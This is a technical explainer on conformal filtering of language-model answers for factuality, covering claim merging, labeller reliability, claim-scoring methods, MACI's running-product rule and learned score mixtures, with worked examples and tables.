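The merged text is assumed to contain only the kept claims, which greatly reduces labelling. An answer with ten claims can produce up to eleven different texts as the threshold rises, counting the empty one. Without the assumption, a labeller would have to judge each of these texts instead of marking the ten claims once.

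Merging the claims can break the assumption by dropping a claim or adding something. Dropping a claim makes the answer less informative, but the rest remains correct unless the dropped claim qualified another. An added statement can be false, and calibration did not test it. If merging puts a falsehood into 2% of answers, a 90% guarantee for the claims becomes an 88% guarantee for the merged answer.

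*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of how to train models to make fewer errors, tests splitting and merging together. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to rebuild biographies from claims that should all have been true. They chose Llama 3 because two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, tended to omit claims. The rebuilt text was 94.4% factual for one set and 92.7% for another. Merging had caused the errors in 5 of the 20 faulty samples they examined.

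Mohri and Hashimoto's published examples include small additions made when the claims were rejoined. An answer listing the actors in the *Fast & Furious* films gained the phrase "star-studded cast", which was not in GPT-4's original. In a problem about the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, the filter deleted GPT-4's mistaken value for the middle term, and the rejoined answer included a new line, i + i⁻²⁵ + i. The line is correct, but it appears to be the kind of extra reasoning that the prompt forbade, and a model that reasons while rejoining claims can also make mistakes. A biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar says he pursued his passion for sports "despite his condition", although the filter had deleted the polio diagnosis that explained the phrase.

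Joining sentences can also create a falsehood without adding any new fact. The name John Estes belongs to a blues guitarist and, according to GPT-4, to a Texas politician. If the filter kept one claim about each and both used only the name "John Estes", the merged text might describe a guitarist who served in the Texas legislature. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that models also do this on their own, combining verifiable facts about different people with the same name into a false account.

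The order of true statements can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Told in a different order, the same events suggest that her outing provoked the violence. The researchers built 1,303 sets of texts with such reorderings and tested whether checkers scored the accurate version above the reordered one. A tool that checks each fact separately, run on GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. The same model scored 64.2 when it read the whole text. The results show that labelling claims one at a time would not catch such errors. Because the reorderings were deliberate, the results do not show how often merging claims would produce one by accident.

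An operator can avoid the assumption by having the labeller judge the merged texts at every threshold, which takes more labelling but extends the guarantee to the prose. It is easier to show the list of kept claims beside the text, as Mohri and Hashimoto suggest. Readers can then spot an invented link because it is missing from the list, which the guarantee covers. This works only if each claim in the list makes sense alone. A list with two claims about "John Estes" would mislead a reader as easily as the merged sentence, whereas one that named "the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes" would not.

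## Who decides which claims are correct

The guarantee covers the list of kept claims, but only as the labeller would judge them. The proof uses only the labels on the calibration answers and the labels that the same labeller would have given to the new answer, not whether the claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto note in a footnote that the guarantee holds for any definition of correctness, whether domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker apply it, provided that every claim gets a yes or a no. The 90% guarantee would hold even for a labeller who accepted every claim, although the filter would then delete nothing and the standard would be meaningless.

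Unlike the claim scorer, the labeller consults a reference and works only during calibration. Labels and scores are easy to confuse, especially when a language model produces both.

If ten people share the labelling and each answer goes to one of them at random, the guarantee applies to the judgment of a randomly chosen member of the group. One member who rejects far more claims than the others can then raise the threshold for everyone. At α = 0.1 the threshold sits near the 90th percentile of the conformity scores, and the tenth of the answers that this member labels can account for most of the scores above it.

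### Where the labels come from

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in the labels of earlier factuality studies that relied on crowd workers (people paid per task online). They finished labelling before running any experiments, so the results could not influence their judgment of unclear cases.

Hand labelling is slow, and researchers who want separate guarantees for many kinds of question need thousands of labelled answers. Most later studies therefore use a language model to label the claims, sometimes with a small check by people.

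| Study and material | Labeller | Reference | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto: 150 answers | the two researchers | Google searches | all labels are human |
| Cherian and colleagues: over 4,000 medical answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | one reference answer per question | none |
| Cherian and colleagues: 8,516 biographies | a language model | passages from Wikipedia | none |
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*: biographies, search-engine questions, mathematics | gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model | Wikipedia pages, long answers, background notes | 200 biography claims, two people |
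| Atabuzzaman and colleagues: descriptions of about 1,500 images | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | the image | 372 claims, one person, plus an earlier check of the GPT-4o labels |

Automatic labels are only as reliable as the reference answers used to produce them. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues took reference answers from an existing benchmark, some written by people and others by language models, and call them "pseudo-ground-truth". In one of the benchmark's four collections, physicians answered 201 of the 1,077 questions and a model answered the rest. For the questions answered by a model, a claim counts as correct if GPT-3.5-Turbo found support for it in that other model's answer.

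A reference can also be out of date. An older shingles vaccine needed only one dose, and if a reference answer described that vaccine, the labeller would reject GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct statement that people need two doses.

For the biographies, a person's Wikipedia page can be too long to show the labeller in full, so a keyword search picked out the most relevant passages. If the search missed the right passage, the labeller would probably reject a true claim. The prompt also listed the verdicts on earlier claims in the same biography to keep the labels consistent. This may help when two claims overlap, but it lets one wrong verdict lead to others.

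In the mathematics part of *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gpt-5-nano wrote the background notes that served as the reference. It also split the answers into claims and labelled them, and in some experiments it wrote the answers too. The dataset supplies a correct final answer for each problem, which limits labelling errors, but a false step that leads to the right result could still be labelled correct.

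### How well automatic labels agree with people

In the same study, two graduate students independently labeled 200 biography claims. gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The researchers conclude that the model performs on a par with an individual person. This is reasonable, but the results also show that one person's labels can be unreliable. The students gave opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 27% of the claims, and one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%. gpt-5-nano disagreed with both students on about 10% of the claims, while each student disagreed with both the other student and the model on 13% to 14%.

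Raw agreement can make a labeller look better than it is. If people accept 90% of the claims in a sample, a program that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report it for their image descriptions, where one person reviewed 372 claims that GPT-5.4 had labelled, 54% of them as correct. The reviewer agreed with the model on 86.0% of the claims. Chance alone would have given about 50%, and kappa was 0.71, which counts as substantial agreement.

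Neither check reports how many of the disagreements were false claims that the model had accepted. That number matters more than the total number of disagreements, because wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one have opposite effects on the guarantee.

### What label errors do to the guarantee

Suppose that a filtered answer contains a false claim. Then either the labeller would have rejected at least one of the kept claims, or the labeller would have accepted them all, including the false one. Calibration holds the probability of a rejection to at most α. Let β be the probability that some kept claim is false but the labeller would mark it correct. Then

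P(some kept claim is false) ≤ α + β.

For example, suppose the filter keeps six claims per answer and each has a 2% chance of being false but accepted by the labeller. Then β is at most 6 × 2%, or 12%, and a stated 90% guarantee drops to 78%. With twenty claims per answer, it would drop to 50%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every error falls in a different answer. If the errors came in pairs, β in the six-claim example would be 6% and the guarantee 84%.

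If a strict labeller never accepts a false claim, β is zero and the guarantee also holds for the truth, even if the labeller rejects some true claims. The labelling prompt in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* encourages this strictness by instructing gpt-5-nano to accept a claim only if the reference text supports it well, and to answer "false" if the case is ambiguous.

Strictness is expensive, though. Consider again a labeller who rejects a random 5% of true claims, this time judging a model that writes eight claims per answer and never makes a mistake. If the filter keeps a share q of the claims, the probability that the labeller accepts everything left in an answer is

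(1 − 0.05q)⁸.

For this to reach 90%, the filter can keep at most 26% of claims, so it would delete about three quarters of them even though the model had made no errors. If the labeller wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, the filter could keep 65%. It could keep every claim only if that rate were about 1.3% or lower.

Real losses should be smaller than this, because labellers probably err most often on vague or obscure claims, which tend to have low scores anyway. But two students disagreed on 27% of claims, so a labelling error rate near 1.3% looks hard to reach. Conformal filters probably delete some text because of labelling mistakes rather than the model's errors.

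### Random errors are the harmless kind

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly reversing a share of the labels on 400 calibration images. The labels were for descriptions of everyday scenes by LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. The researchers set the threshold with the altered labels and measured the result on 100 test images with the original labels. They aimed to keep the expected share of false claims at or below 10%, or 17% after their correction.

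| Labels reversed | Threshold | False share on test images | Answers left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

The errors made the filter safer and much less useful. Most claims above a sensible threshold are true, so a random reversal usually turns a correct label into an incorrect one. If a share e of the kept claims is false and the experimenter reverses a share ε of the labels, the false share that calibration sees is

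e + ε(1 − 2e).

If 5% of the kept claims are false and 10% of the labels are reversed, the apparent error rate is 14%. Whenever fewer than half of the kept claims are false, reversed labels make the apparent error rate higher than the real one, so calibration raises the threshold.

The same reasoning accounts for most of the empty answers. With 400 calibration images, the method adds a safety margin of about 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes only if the average false share in calibration is at most 4.6%. At 15% reversal, an answer containing only true claims has an apparent false share of 15% on average, while an empty answer counts as zero. To bring the average down to 4.6%, at least 69% of answers must be empty, even if every remaining claim is true. In the experiment, 77% were empty.

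In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found the same pattern in a different task. Their system uses a language model to pick the better of two chatbot answers, or to abstain when it is too uncertain. The target is that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts disagree with human preferences. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and correct calibration labels, the system accepted 55% of verdicts on one benchmark, and 9.9% of those were wrong. With 5% of the calibration labels reversed, it accepted 15%. With 10% reversed it accepted 2%, and with 20% reversed almost none. Reversing 10% of the labels makes even a perfect judge look wrong 10% of the time, which is already the most the target allows.

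Badshah and colleagues describe this as the desirable way to fail, since the system abstains more instead of violating its guarantee. That is true of random errors, but the experiments reverse labels regardless of what the claims are about, so they don't show that conformal methods are robust to bad labels in general. The image experiment also treats the original labels, which GPT-4o produced, as the truth. Any mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently is therefore in both the calibration labels and the test labels, and the experiment cannot detect it.

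### When the labeller shares the model's mistakes

Labelling errors are dangerous when the labeller accepts a false claim that has a high score. Suppose that many web pages give the wrong year for a politician's death and that a language model has learned it. The model will probably repeat that year whenever it is asked, so the claim gets a top score. If the labeller is the same model, or one with similar training data, and judges from memory, it will accept the claim. The claim then enters the calibration data as correct, so the threshold is not raised to exclude it.

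If one kept claim in twenty is a shared mistake of this kind and the filter keeps six claims per answer, about 26% of answers contain at least one such mistake, even though the stated guarantee is still 90%. Testing the filter on a thousand more answers would confirm the 90% as long as the same labeller judged them, which is how studies with automatic labels usually measure their results. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that systematic bias in the labels could make the calibrated threshold too permissive.

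Mistakes shared by the labeller and the score also make a filter look better. When the labeller accepts false claims that score highly, labels and scores agree more closely, the threshold falls, and the filter keeps more text. An operator who chooses between two labellers by how much text survives could easily pick the worse one.

The best protection against labelling errors is a reference that the answering model did not write and does not already agree with. A labeller can still misread a good reference, but it has less need to rely on memory. By this standard, the physicians' answers in the medical benchmark are better references than the model-written ones. In both cases, though, the labeller was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrote the answers being labelled and supplied the scores. A labeller from a different developer may help, but models trained on much of the same web text can share errors.

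### Using a few human labels well

In the image study and the biography check, the researchers validated the automatic labels against human ones and reported the agreement rate, but did not adjust the threshold. A few hundred human labels can also be used to correct the threshold, in several ways.

For a single overall guarantee, the simplest approach is to calibrate on human labels only. Automatic labels are still useful for developing the score, which doesn't need a guarantee. Badshah and colleagues varied the number of human labels from 50 to 1,000 and found that the error rate stayed within the target at every size, but the system accepted fewer verdicts when it had fewer labels. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B judged comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, the system accepted 26% of verdicts with 50 labels, 38% with 200, 42% with 500 and 43% with 1,000. They advise that 200 labels provide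 most of the benefit.

Their task needs one label per case. Claim filtering needs one for each claim, so 200 answers with ten claims each would mean 2,000 verdicts. Under the no-false-claim target, however, only the highest-scoring false claim in each answer affects the threshold, and this allows a shortcut:

1. The automatic labeller marks every claim in the answer.
2. Software finds the highest-scoring claim that the labeller rejected.
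3. A person checks only the claims that score above it.
4. The answer's conformity score is the highest score among the claims that either the person or the program rejected.

If the program's first rejection is the claim ranked fifth out of ten, the person checks only the four claims above it, because nothing below the fifth can change the conformity score. The person finds any false claims the program accepted among those four, so the score is never too low, provided that the person accepts no false claims. The guarantee therefore holds for the person's standard even if the program accepts many false claims. If the program rejects a true claim, the score may be too high, and the filter then removes more claims than necessary. The person can avoid this by also checking the rejected claim and, if it is true, continuing down the list.

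Software should shuffle the selected claims before showing them, so that the person checking them cannot guess the scores from the order. For a target of at most k false claims, the check stops at the (k + 1)th rejection. Targets based on the share of false claims need a label for every claim, so the check cannot stop early.

Some operators need thousands of automatic labels, for instance to provide a guarantee for each of many groups. They can use human labels to estimate β and then subtract it. They set the threshold with the automatic labels, run the filter on a fresh random sample of answers, and have a person look for false claims that the filter kept and the automatic labeller accepted. The table shows the sample size needed to establish with 95% confidence that β is below a given limit, depending on how many answers the person finds with such a claim.

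| Limit on β | None found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 answers | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 answers | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 answers | 236 | 313 |

To promise 90%, an operator could calibrate on automatic labels at α = 0.05 and use the sample to show that β is at most 5%. The sample needs 59 answers if the person finds no wrong acceptances. Empty answers count toward the sample but need no reading, so if the filter empties half the answers, the person reads about 30.

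The saving requires deleting more text, since calibrating at 5% removes more than calibrating at 10%. The result also depends on the sample being representative, and separate guarantees for each group require a sample from each. An operator who needs only one overall guarantee gains little from this and would do better to label 200 answers by hand.

Human labels can also improve the automatic labeller itself. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of 38 to 174 automatic judges, each of which decides which of two chatbot answers is better. A small set of comparisons with known results shows how often each judge is right, and the judge's vote then gets a weight to match. A judge that is right on c of n comparisons has the weight

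log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1)).

A judge that is right 70 times out of 100 gets a weight of 0.83, one that is right 50 times gets zero, and one that is right 30 times gets −0.83. Because a negative weight reverses a judge's votes, a judge that is wrong 70 times is as useful as one that is right 70 times. The method then uses the known results to turn the weighted total into a probability.

After this step, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges alone on all four benchmarks. On one of them, the whole panel needed 75 known results to reach the quality that the best five reached only with more than 300. Li recommends the method when at least 30 known results are available, although the sharp improvement near 30 depends on the formula used in the last step.

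To filter claims, an operator could count a claim as correct only if the panel's probability is above, say, 98%. This would be a new use, since Li's judges compare answers and do not check facts. On one benchmark, before the final calibration step, the best three judges picked the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the full panel of 38. The extra judges therefore help only if the operator has enough known results to calibrate the probabilities. A panel also does not remove mistakes that all its judges share. If every judge has learned the same wrong year for the politician's death, they will all vote for it. The operator might find from the known results that unanimous votes are wrong 3% of the time, but not which ones are wrong, so the 98% rule would reject them all.

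Human labels also need checking, because the bound α + β applies to any labeller. With only one labeller, β is unknown. If a second person independently labels some of the same claims, the disagreements show how much the labels depend on who assigns them. When the two cannot agree on whether the reference supports a claim, the safe choice is to count it as incorrect.

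## Scoring how reliable each claim is

A claim score has to be ready within seconds of the model's answer, so it is only a guess. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the operator fixes the scoring rule before calibration and applies it the same way to calibration answers and new ones.

A bad scoring rule makes the filter remove more claims than necessary to meet the guarantee. Suppose every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. The filter removes claims that score at or below τ, so an answer passes if both false claims do, which happens with probability τ². A 90% guarantee needs τ = √0.9, or about 0.95, so the filter keeps about 5% of the claims. An oracle that scores every true claim 1 and every false claim 0 would keep all eight true claims with at least the same guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto used these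 two rules as the extremes for comparison. The oracle is unusable in practice because it needs the true/false labels.

Even a good score gives no guarantee without calibration. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) filtered biographies with a resampling score (explained below) and a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. The filter kept 97% of the claims, but only 12% of the filtered biographies contained no false claims.

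With a single threshold, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 doesn't change which claims are kept, because the threshold is squared too. The scores therefore need not be probabilities, but they must be comparable across answers. If a model scores claims about one person higher than equally reliable claims about another, a single threshold treats the two biographies differently.

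### Recipes and costs

The main scores require very different amounts of work. In this table, a call is one request to a language model, and the answer being scored has ten claims.

| Score | How to compute it | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | earlier claims score higher | none |
| Stated confidence | ask a model for a number from 0 to 1 | none to ten calls |
| Token probability | ask for T or F and read the probability of T | one call |
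| Resampling | answer the question five more times and count support | ten calls |
| Entailment | have a small model compare each claim with a reference | a search and ten runs of the small model |

As a baseline, Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims by order of appearance. The jth of n claims gets the score n − j, so a threshold of 4 deletes the last five claims of every answer, whatever its length. This may beat random scoring because models tend to state the best-known facts first. For example, GPT-4's biography of Michael Valpy begins with his nationality and profession.

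They also tried replacing each claim's score with its rank within its answer, divided by n. The filter then removed a more similar share of claims from each answer but deleted more claims overall, probably because the best claim in a bad answer ranks as high as the best claim in a good one.

Getting a model to state its confidence takes little extra computation if the prompt that splits the response into claims also asks for a score, as Mohri and Hashimoto's did. Their prompt reserved 1 for obvious facts, such as that the earth is round, and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so a true but obscure birthday should score low. Cherian and colleagues used a separate call that listed all the claims and asked for the probability of each to three significant figures. Noh and colleagues had the model reason first and then place the claim on a scale, with 0.8 to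 0.9 for claims that experts widely accept and 0.4 to 0.6 for debated or uncertain ones. They found little difference between scoring claims one at a time and showing the model the whole list.

The token probability score uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to mark each claim T or F and read off the probability of the letter it wrote. The useful score is the probability of T, so if the model writes F with probability 0.9, the score is about 0.1. This method needs only one letter of output per claim, but it works only if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

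Resampling tests whether the model makes the same claim when it answers again. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write the five extra answers at a setting that lets the content vary. For each extra answer, another call scored every claim 1 if the answer supported it, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if it did not mention it. Cherian and colleagues average the five scores, so a claim that three answers support scores 0.6 if the other two don't mention it and 0.2 if they contradict it.

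The score measures consistency, so a true detail that the model seldom mentions gets a low score, while a mistake that it always repeats gets the highest score. Resampling is also slow. In Noh and colleagues' timings with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, it took 3.25 seconds per biography, compared with 1.20 seconds for stated confidence.

An entailment model is a small model trained to estimate whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares three ways of using one. The document-level score compares the claim with the whole reference text, while the other two compare it with each sentence separately. The conservative version rejects the claim if any sentence contradicts it, and the average version takes the mean over the sentences relevant to the claim. Like claims, single sentences can mislead without context.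 For example, "He moved there in 1990" can't support a claim unless the reader knows who moved and where.

Entailment scoring can catch a mistake that the model always repeats, because it compares claims with a reference text from outside the model, but it needs a good reference for every new question. In the study, the scorer used the same reference as the labeller, and the researchers assumed that it was sufficient to answer the question. In practice, a search will sometimes return the wrong page, leaving true claims unsupported.

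### Why one confident mistake matters so much

Under the no-false-claim target, an answer's conformity score is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If three false claims score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.95, the conformity score is 0.95. The scorer correctly gave the other two claims low scores, but those scores don't affect the threshold.

The threshold τ depends on the answers where the scorer makes its worst mistakes. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest conformity score, which is the lowest of the ten highest. A scorer can therefore improve greatly on the other 89 answers without changing τ.

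This makes a scorer's average accuracy a poor guide to its usefulness. Imagine a scorer that gives its top mark to only 2% of false claims, independently of one another, and a model whose answers each contain six false claims. The share of answers with at least one false claim at the top mark is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%.

This is more than 10%, so with a large calibration set the threshold for a 90% guarantee is the top mark. No claim can score higher, so the filter deletes everything. The scorer is useless at this target even though it recognized 98% of the false claims, but it might work well at 85%. A target that allows k false claims is easier to meet, because the k highest-scoring false claims in each answer don't count.

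Scores with few possible values run into this problem sooner. A yes-or-no score has only two values, so the filter keeps nothing once the scorer approves a false claim in more than a tenth of the calibration answers. Resampling five times gives eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and many claims share the top one. Mohri and Hashimoto broke such ties with GPT-4's stated confidence, then with a tiny random number. Breaking ties lets the threshold separate claims that would otherwise be kept or removed together, and it does not weaken the guarantee, which holds for any score.

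An operator choosing between scorers should calibrate each one at the intended factuality level and count the true claims it keeps. This comparison needs labelled answers separate from those used for the final calibration. Picking the scorer that does best on the calibration answers makes those answers look easier than new ones, so the guarantee no longer follows.

### How the scores compare

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* has the broadest comparison of these methods. In the main scorer tests, gpt-5-nano wrote the answers and open models scored the claims. For stated confidence, the researchers tested 16 prompts, which combined four choices in every possible way:

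- a number from 0 to 1, or a yes-or-no verdict
- one response, or five responses combined
- reasoning before the score, or no reasoning
- quoting the supporting passage, or not quoting it

As expected from the two-value problem, numerical scores consistently worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, most clearly in mathematics. Combining five responses also helped consistently. Reasoning and quoting helped only some models at some targets and lengthened every response, so they are hard to recommend.

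The filter also kept more true claims on biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions when Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was given the reference text for scoring. Three other models improved with the reference too, although the gain was modest for the smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B.

Larger scorers were not reliably better. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, performance rose with size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. But in the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model sometimes beat much larger ones, and SmolLM2 showed no pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not consistently outperform gpt-oss-20b. One possible reason is that these scorers could check each claim against a reference instead of relying on facts learned in training. Size may matter more for scorers without a reference, which these experiments did not test.

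The entailment models are far smaller than any of the larger language models, and on biographies the document-level score matched or beat stated confidence. The study estimates the computing work for 2,000 tokens, half of them read and half written:

| Model | Parameters in use | Operations | Relative to DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (document entailment) | 184 million | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| RoBERTa (sentence entailment) | 356 million | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 |
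| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 |

The researchers report using more than 100 times less compute than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates give a ratio of only 29 for a single response. Five responses per claim would raise it to between about 90 and 150, depending on whether the model has to reread the prompt each time. Either way, an operator with good reference texts can score claims with little compute.

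The result did not carry over to mathematics, where stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. The background notes used as references were written under a prompt that forbade any part of the solution. A line such as i⁴⁵ = i does not appear in such notes, so checking it takes a calculation. The model was instructed to do that calculation when stating its confidence, but an entailment model is not built to do it. The section on claims that depend on other claims covers scores trained specifically for reasoning steps.

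No scorer solved the problem of strict targets. On biographies, all of them kept few true claims when the guarantee was high.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A single threshold tests each claim separately, but the standard applies to the whole answer. Suppose that every claim in two answers has a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with three claims is then free of error with probability 0.97³, or 91%, and one with twenty claims with probability 54%. Because every claim has the same probability, a threshold on that probability keeps all the claims in both answers or removes them all.

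Noh and colleagues built a method called MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference) that takes this accumulation into account. It ranks the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities while moving down the list. The filter keeps claims for as long as the running product stays at or above a threshold. Here is an answer with five claims:

| Rank | Estimated probability | Running product |
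|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.498 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the filter keeps the first three claims. If the probabilities are right and the claims are independent, the filtered answer has a 92.2% chance of containing no error. That is slightly better than 90%, so the method uses up the slack with a random draw. It also keeps the fourth claim with probability

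(0.922 − 0.900) / (0.922 − 0.830) = 0.24 (or 0.235 before rounding).

The average chance of an error-free answer is then exactly 90%. As a side effect, two users who receive the same answer from the model can see different filtered versions.

At the same threshold of 0.9, the filter would keep all three claims in the shorter answer above but only three of the twenty in the longer one. This keeps short answers whole, whereas a single threshold would have to cut them along with the long ones.

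In practice the probabilities are only estimates, so MACI still sets its threshold by calibration. If the fourth claim in the table is false, the conformity score is between 0.830 and 0.922, depending on the random draw. The usual method would give 0.90, the false claim's own score.

Noh and colleagues argue that the usual conformity score depends too heavily on one claim. A scoring error on that claim can raise the threshold and delete many true claims, and the other scores go unused. MACI's running product uses every claim ranked above the first false one, which should make it steadier. This dilutes mistakes further down the list, but it doesn't help when the false claim ranks first. If the model gives a false claim 0.99 and everything else less, the product starts with that claim and the conformity score is at least 0.99, so the mistake does as much harm as before.

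The product also assumes that claims are independent. When a model has confused two people with the same name, its claims tend to be wrong together, and the product is then an inaccurate estimate of the chance that all of them are true. Calibration corrects for this on average but does not identify the affected answers.

To separate the effect of the product rule from the quality of the scores, Noh and colleagues gave every method the same resampling score. They tested medical questions sorted into three groups by the risk of false claims. At a 90% target, their method, MACI, kept 36% of the claims in the riskiest group, against 22% for Cherian and colleagues' method, and it was 7 to 8 points ahead in the other two. Replacing the resampling score with their own three-model score added at most another 5 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the product rule and MACI's separate threshold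 for each group, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

The experiments may have used a different rule from the one in the main text. According to an appendix, the software multiplies the complements, 1 − p, starting from the least reliable claim, which can cut the ranked list at a different place.

### Three models instead of one

MACI needs better probability estimates than a single threshold does, because it uses their values as well as their order. Noh and colleagues take stated probabilities from three open models of late 2024, Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, and average them with weights that sum to 1. If the models give a claim 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined score is

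0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.77.

An ensemble of this kind, like a panel of automatic labellers, helps only when its members make different mistakes. The three models differed substantially in which false medical claims they identified as false, so a false claim that one model scored highly often got a low score from another.

The ideal weights would bring the combined score as close as possible to each claim's actual probability of being true, but nobody can observe that probability. The labels only mark claims as true or false, and fitting weights to them directly tends to push scores towards 0 and 1. Noh and colleagues instead look for the weights that let through the fewest false claims when the cut-off is set to pass a fixed share of true claims. They do this on labelled answers set aside for the purpose, with separate weights for each group of questions. The optimized mixture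 let through fewer false claims than a plain average, which did better than a single model.

They also proved a bound that links errors in the score to the amount of text kept. Let p\* be the true probability of a claim, p the estimate, and V the average of (p − p\*)². For a given cut-off τ, the estimate changes a claim's fate only if p and p\* fall on opposite sides of τ. In that case p\* lies within some distance ε of the cut-off, or the estimate is wrong by more than ε. By Markov's inequality, the second event has probability at most V/ε². For the first, the proof assumes a limit of Cε^β, where C and β describe how thinly true probabilities are spread around the cut-off. The gap in retention is therefore at most

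V/ε² + Cε^β,

and the best choice of ε makes this proportional to V^(β/(β+2)).

The bound is loose. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly around the cut-off, so that C = 2 and β = 1. If estimates are typically off by 0.1, V is 0.01 and the best ε is about 0.22, which allows a gap of 65 percentage points. A typical error of 0.02 still allows 22 points. The proof also covers only a fixed cut-off on single claims, not the running product or a calibrated threshold. The gap can go in either direction, since a bad score may keep too many claims or too few. The bound gives a reason to expect better estimates to help, but an operator could not use it to predict retention.

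### Learning how to mix different scores

MACI combines one type of score from three models. Cherian and colleagues combined four types of score from GPT-3.5-Turbo: resampling, stated confidence, token probability and order of appearance. Their mixed score is a weighted sum, and they choose the weights to maximize the number of claims left after calibration. They call the method conditional boosting, and it repeats four steps:

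1. Split a set of labelled answers at random into two parts.
2. Compute the mixed scores with the current weights and calibrate the threshold on the first part.
3. Count the claims in the second part that score above the threshold.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that increases the count.

The count includes both true and false claims, but the calibration in step 2 limits how many false claims can get through. Step 4 is difficult because finding the right direction takes a derivative, the rate at which the count changes with each weight, and a count that jumps by whole claims has no useful derivative. Cherian and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve, so a claim just below the threshold counts as partly kept.

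The threshold τ also changes with the weights. In the simplest version of the method, τ is the conformity score of one calibration answer, which is the mixed score of one false claim. A small change in the weights therefore changes τ by exactly as much as it changes that claim's score.

An example with two scores shows how this helps. Suppose a false claim sets the threshold and has a resampling score of 0.2 and a stated confidence of 0.9. A true claim in another answer has a resampling score of 0.6 and a stated confidence of 0.4.

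| Weights (resampling, stated confidence) | Threshold | Score of the true claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | deleted |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.54 | kept |

Moving weight towards resampling both lowers the threshold and raises the true claim's score. After a large enough change, a different false claim sets the threshold, so at every step the procedure rechecks which claim sets it. The procedure took 1,000 steps in the medical experiment.

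The thresholds in that experiment also varied with features of the question and answer, such as their length, as a later section explains. So each threshold depends on the conformity scores of five calibration answers instead of one. The threshold is still a linear combination of those scores, so the same approach gives the derivative.

Calibration needs separate answers from those used to learn the weights, because the weights fit those answers and make the mixed score look better on them than it is. Cherian and colleagues learned the weights on 1,421 medical answers and calibrated on 2,354 others. At a 90% target, the filter kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% using resampling alone. They did not report results for an equal-weight mixture on the medical questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on learning the weights. Someone with 200 hand-labelled answers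 would probably do better to choose one score in advance and use all 200 for calibration.

For biographies, they also learned a mixture of the three scores that don't need resampling, and it kept more text than the unlearned version. They still used resampling in their main biography experiments because it performed better.

Maximizing the amount of text kept can also harm particular groups of questions. If the guarantee is only an average, the weights that keep the most text can be ones that concentrate errors in the hardest cases. Cherian and colleagues showed this with artificial data, using the task of predicting a range for a number that varied much more in some cases than in others. An earlier learning method, which enforced only the average guarantee, produced shorter ranges but missed its target badly in the most variable cases. Cherian and colleagues' method, which applied the case-by-case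 threshold during learning, stayed close to the target throughout.

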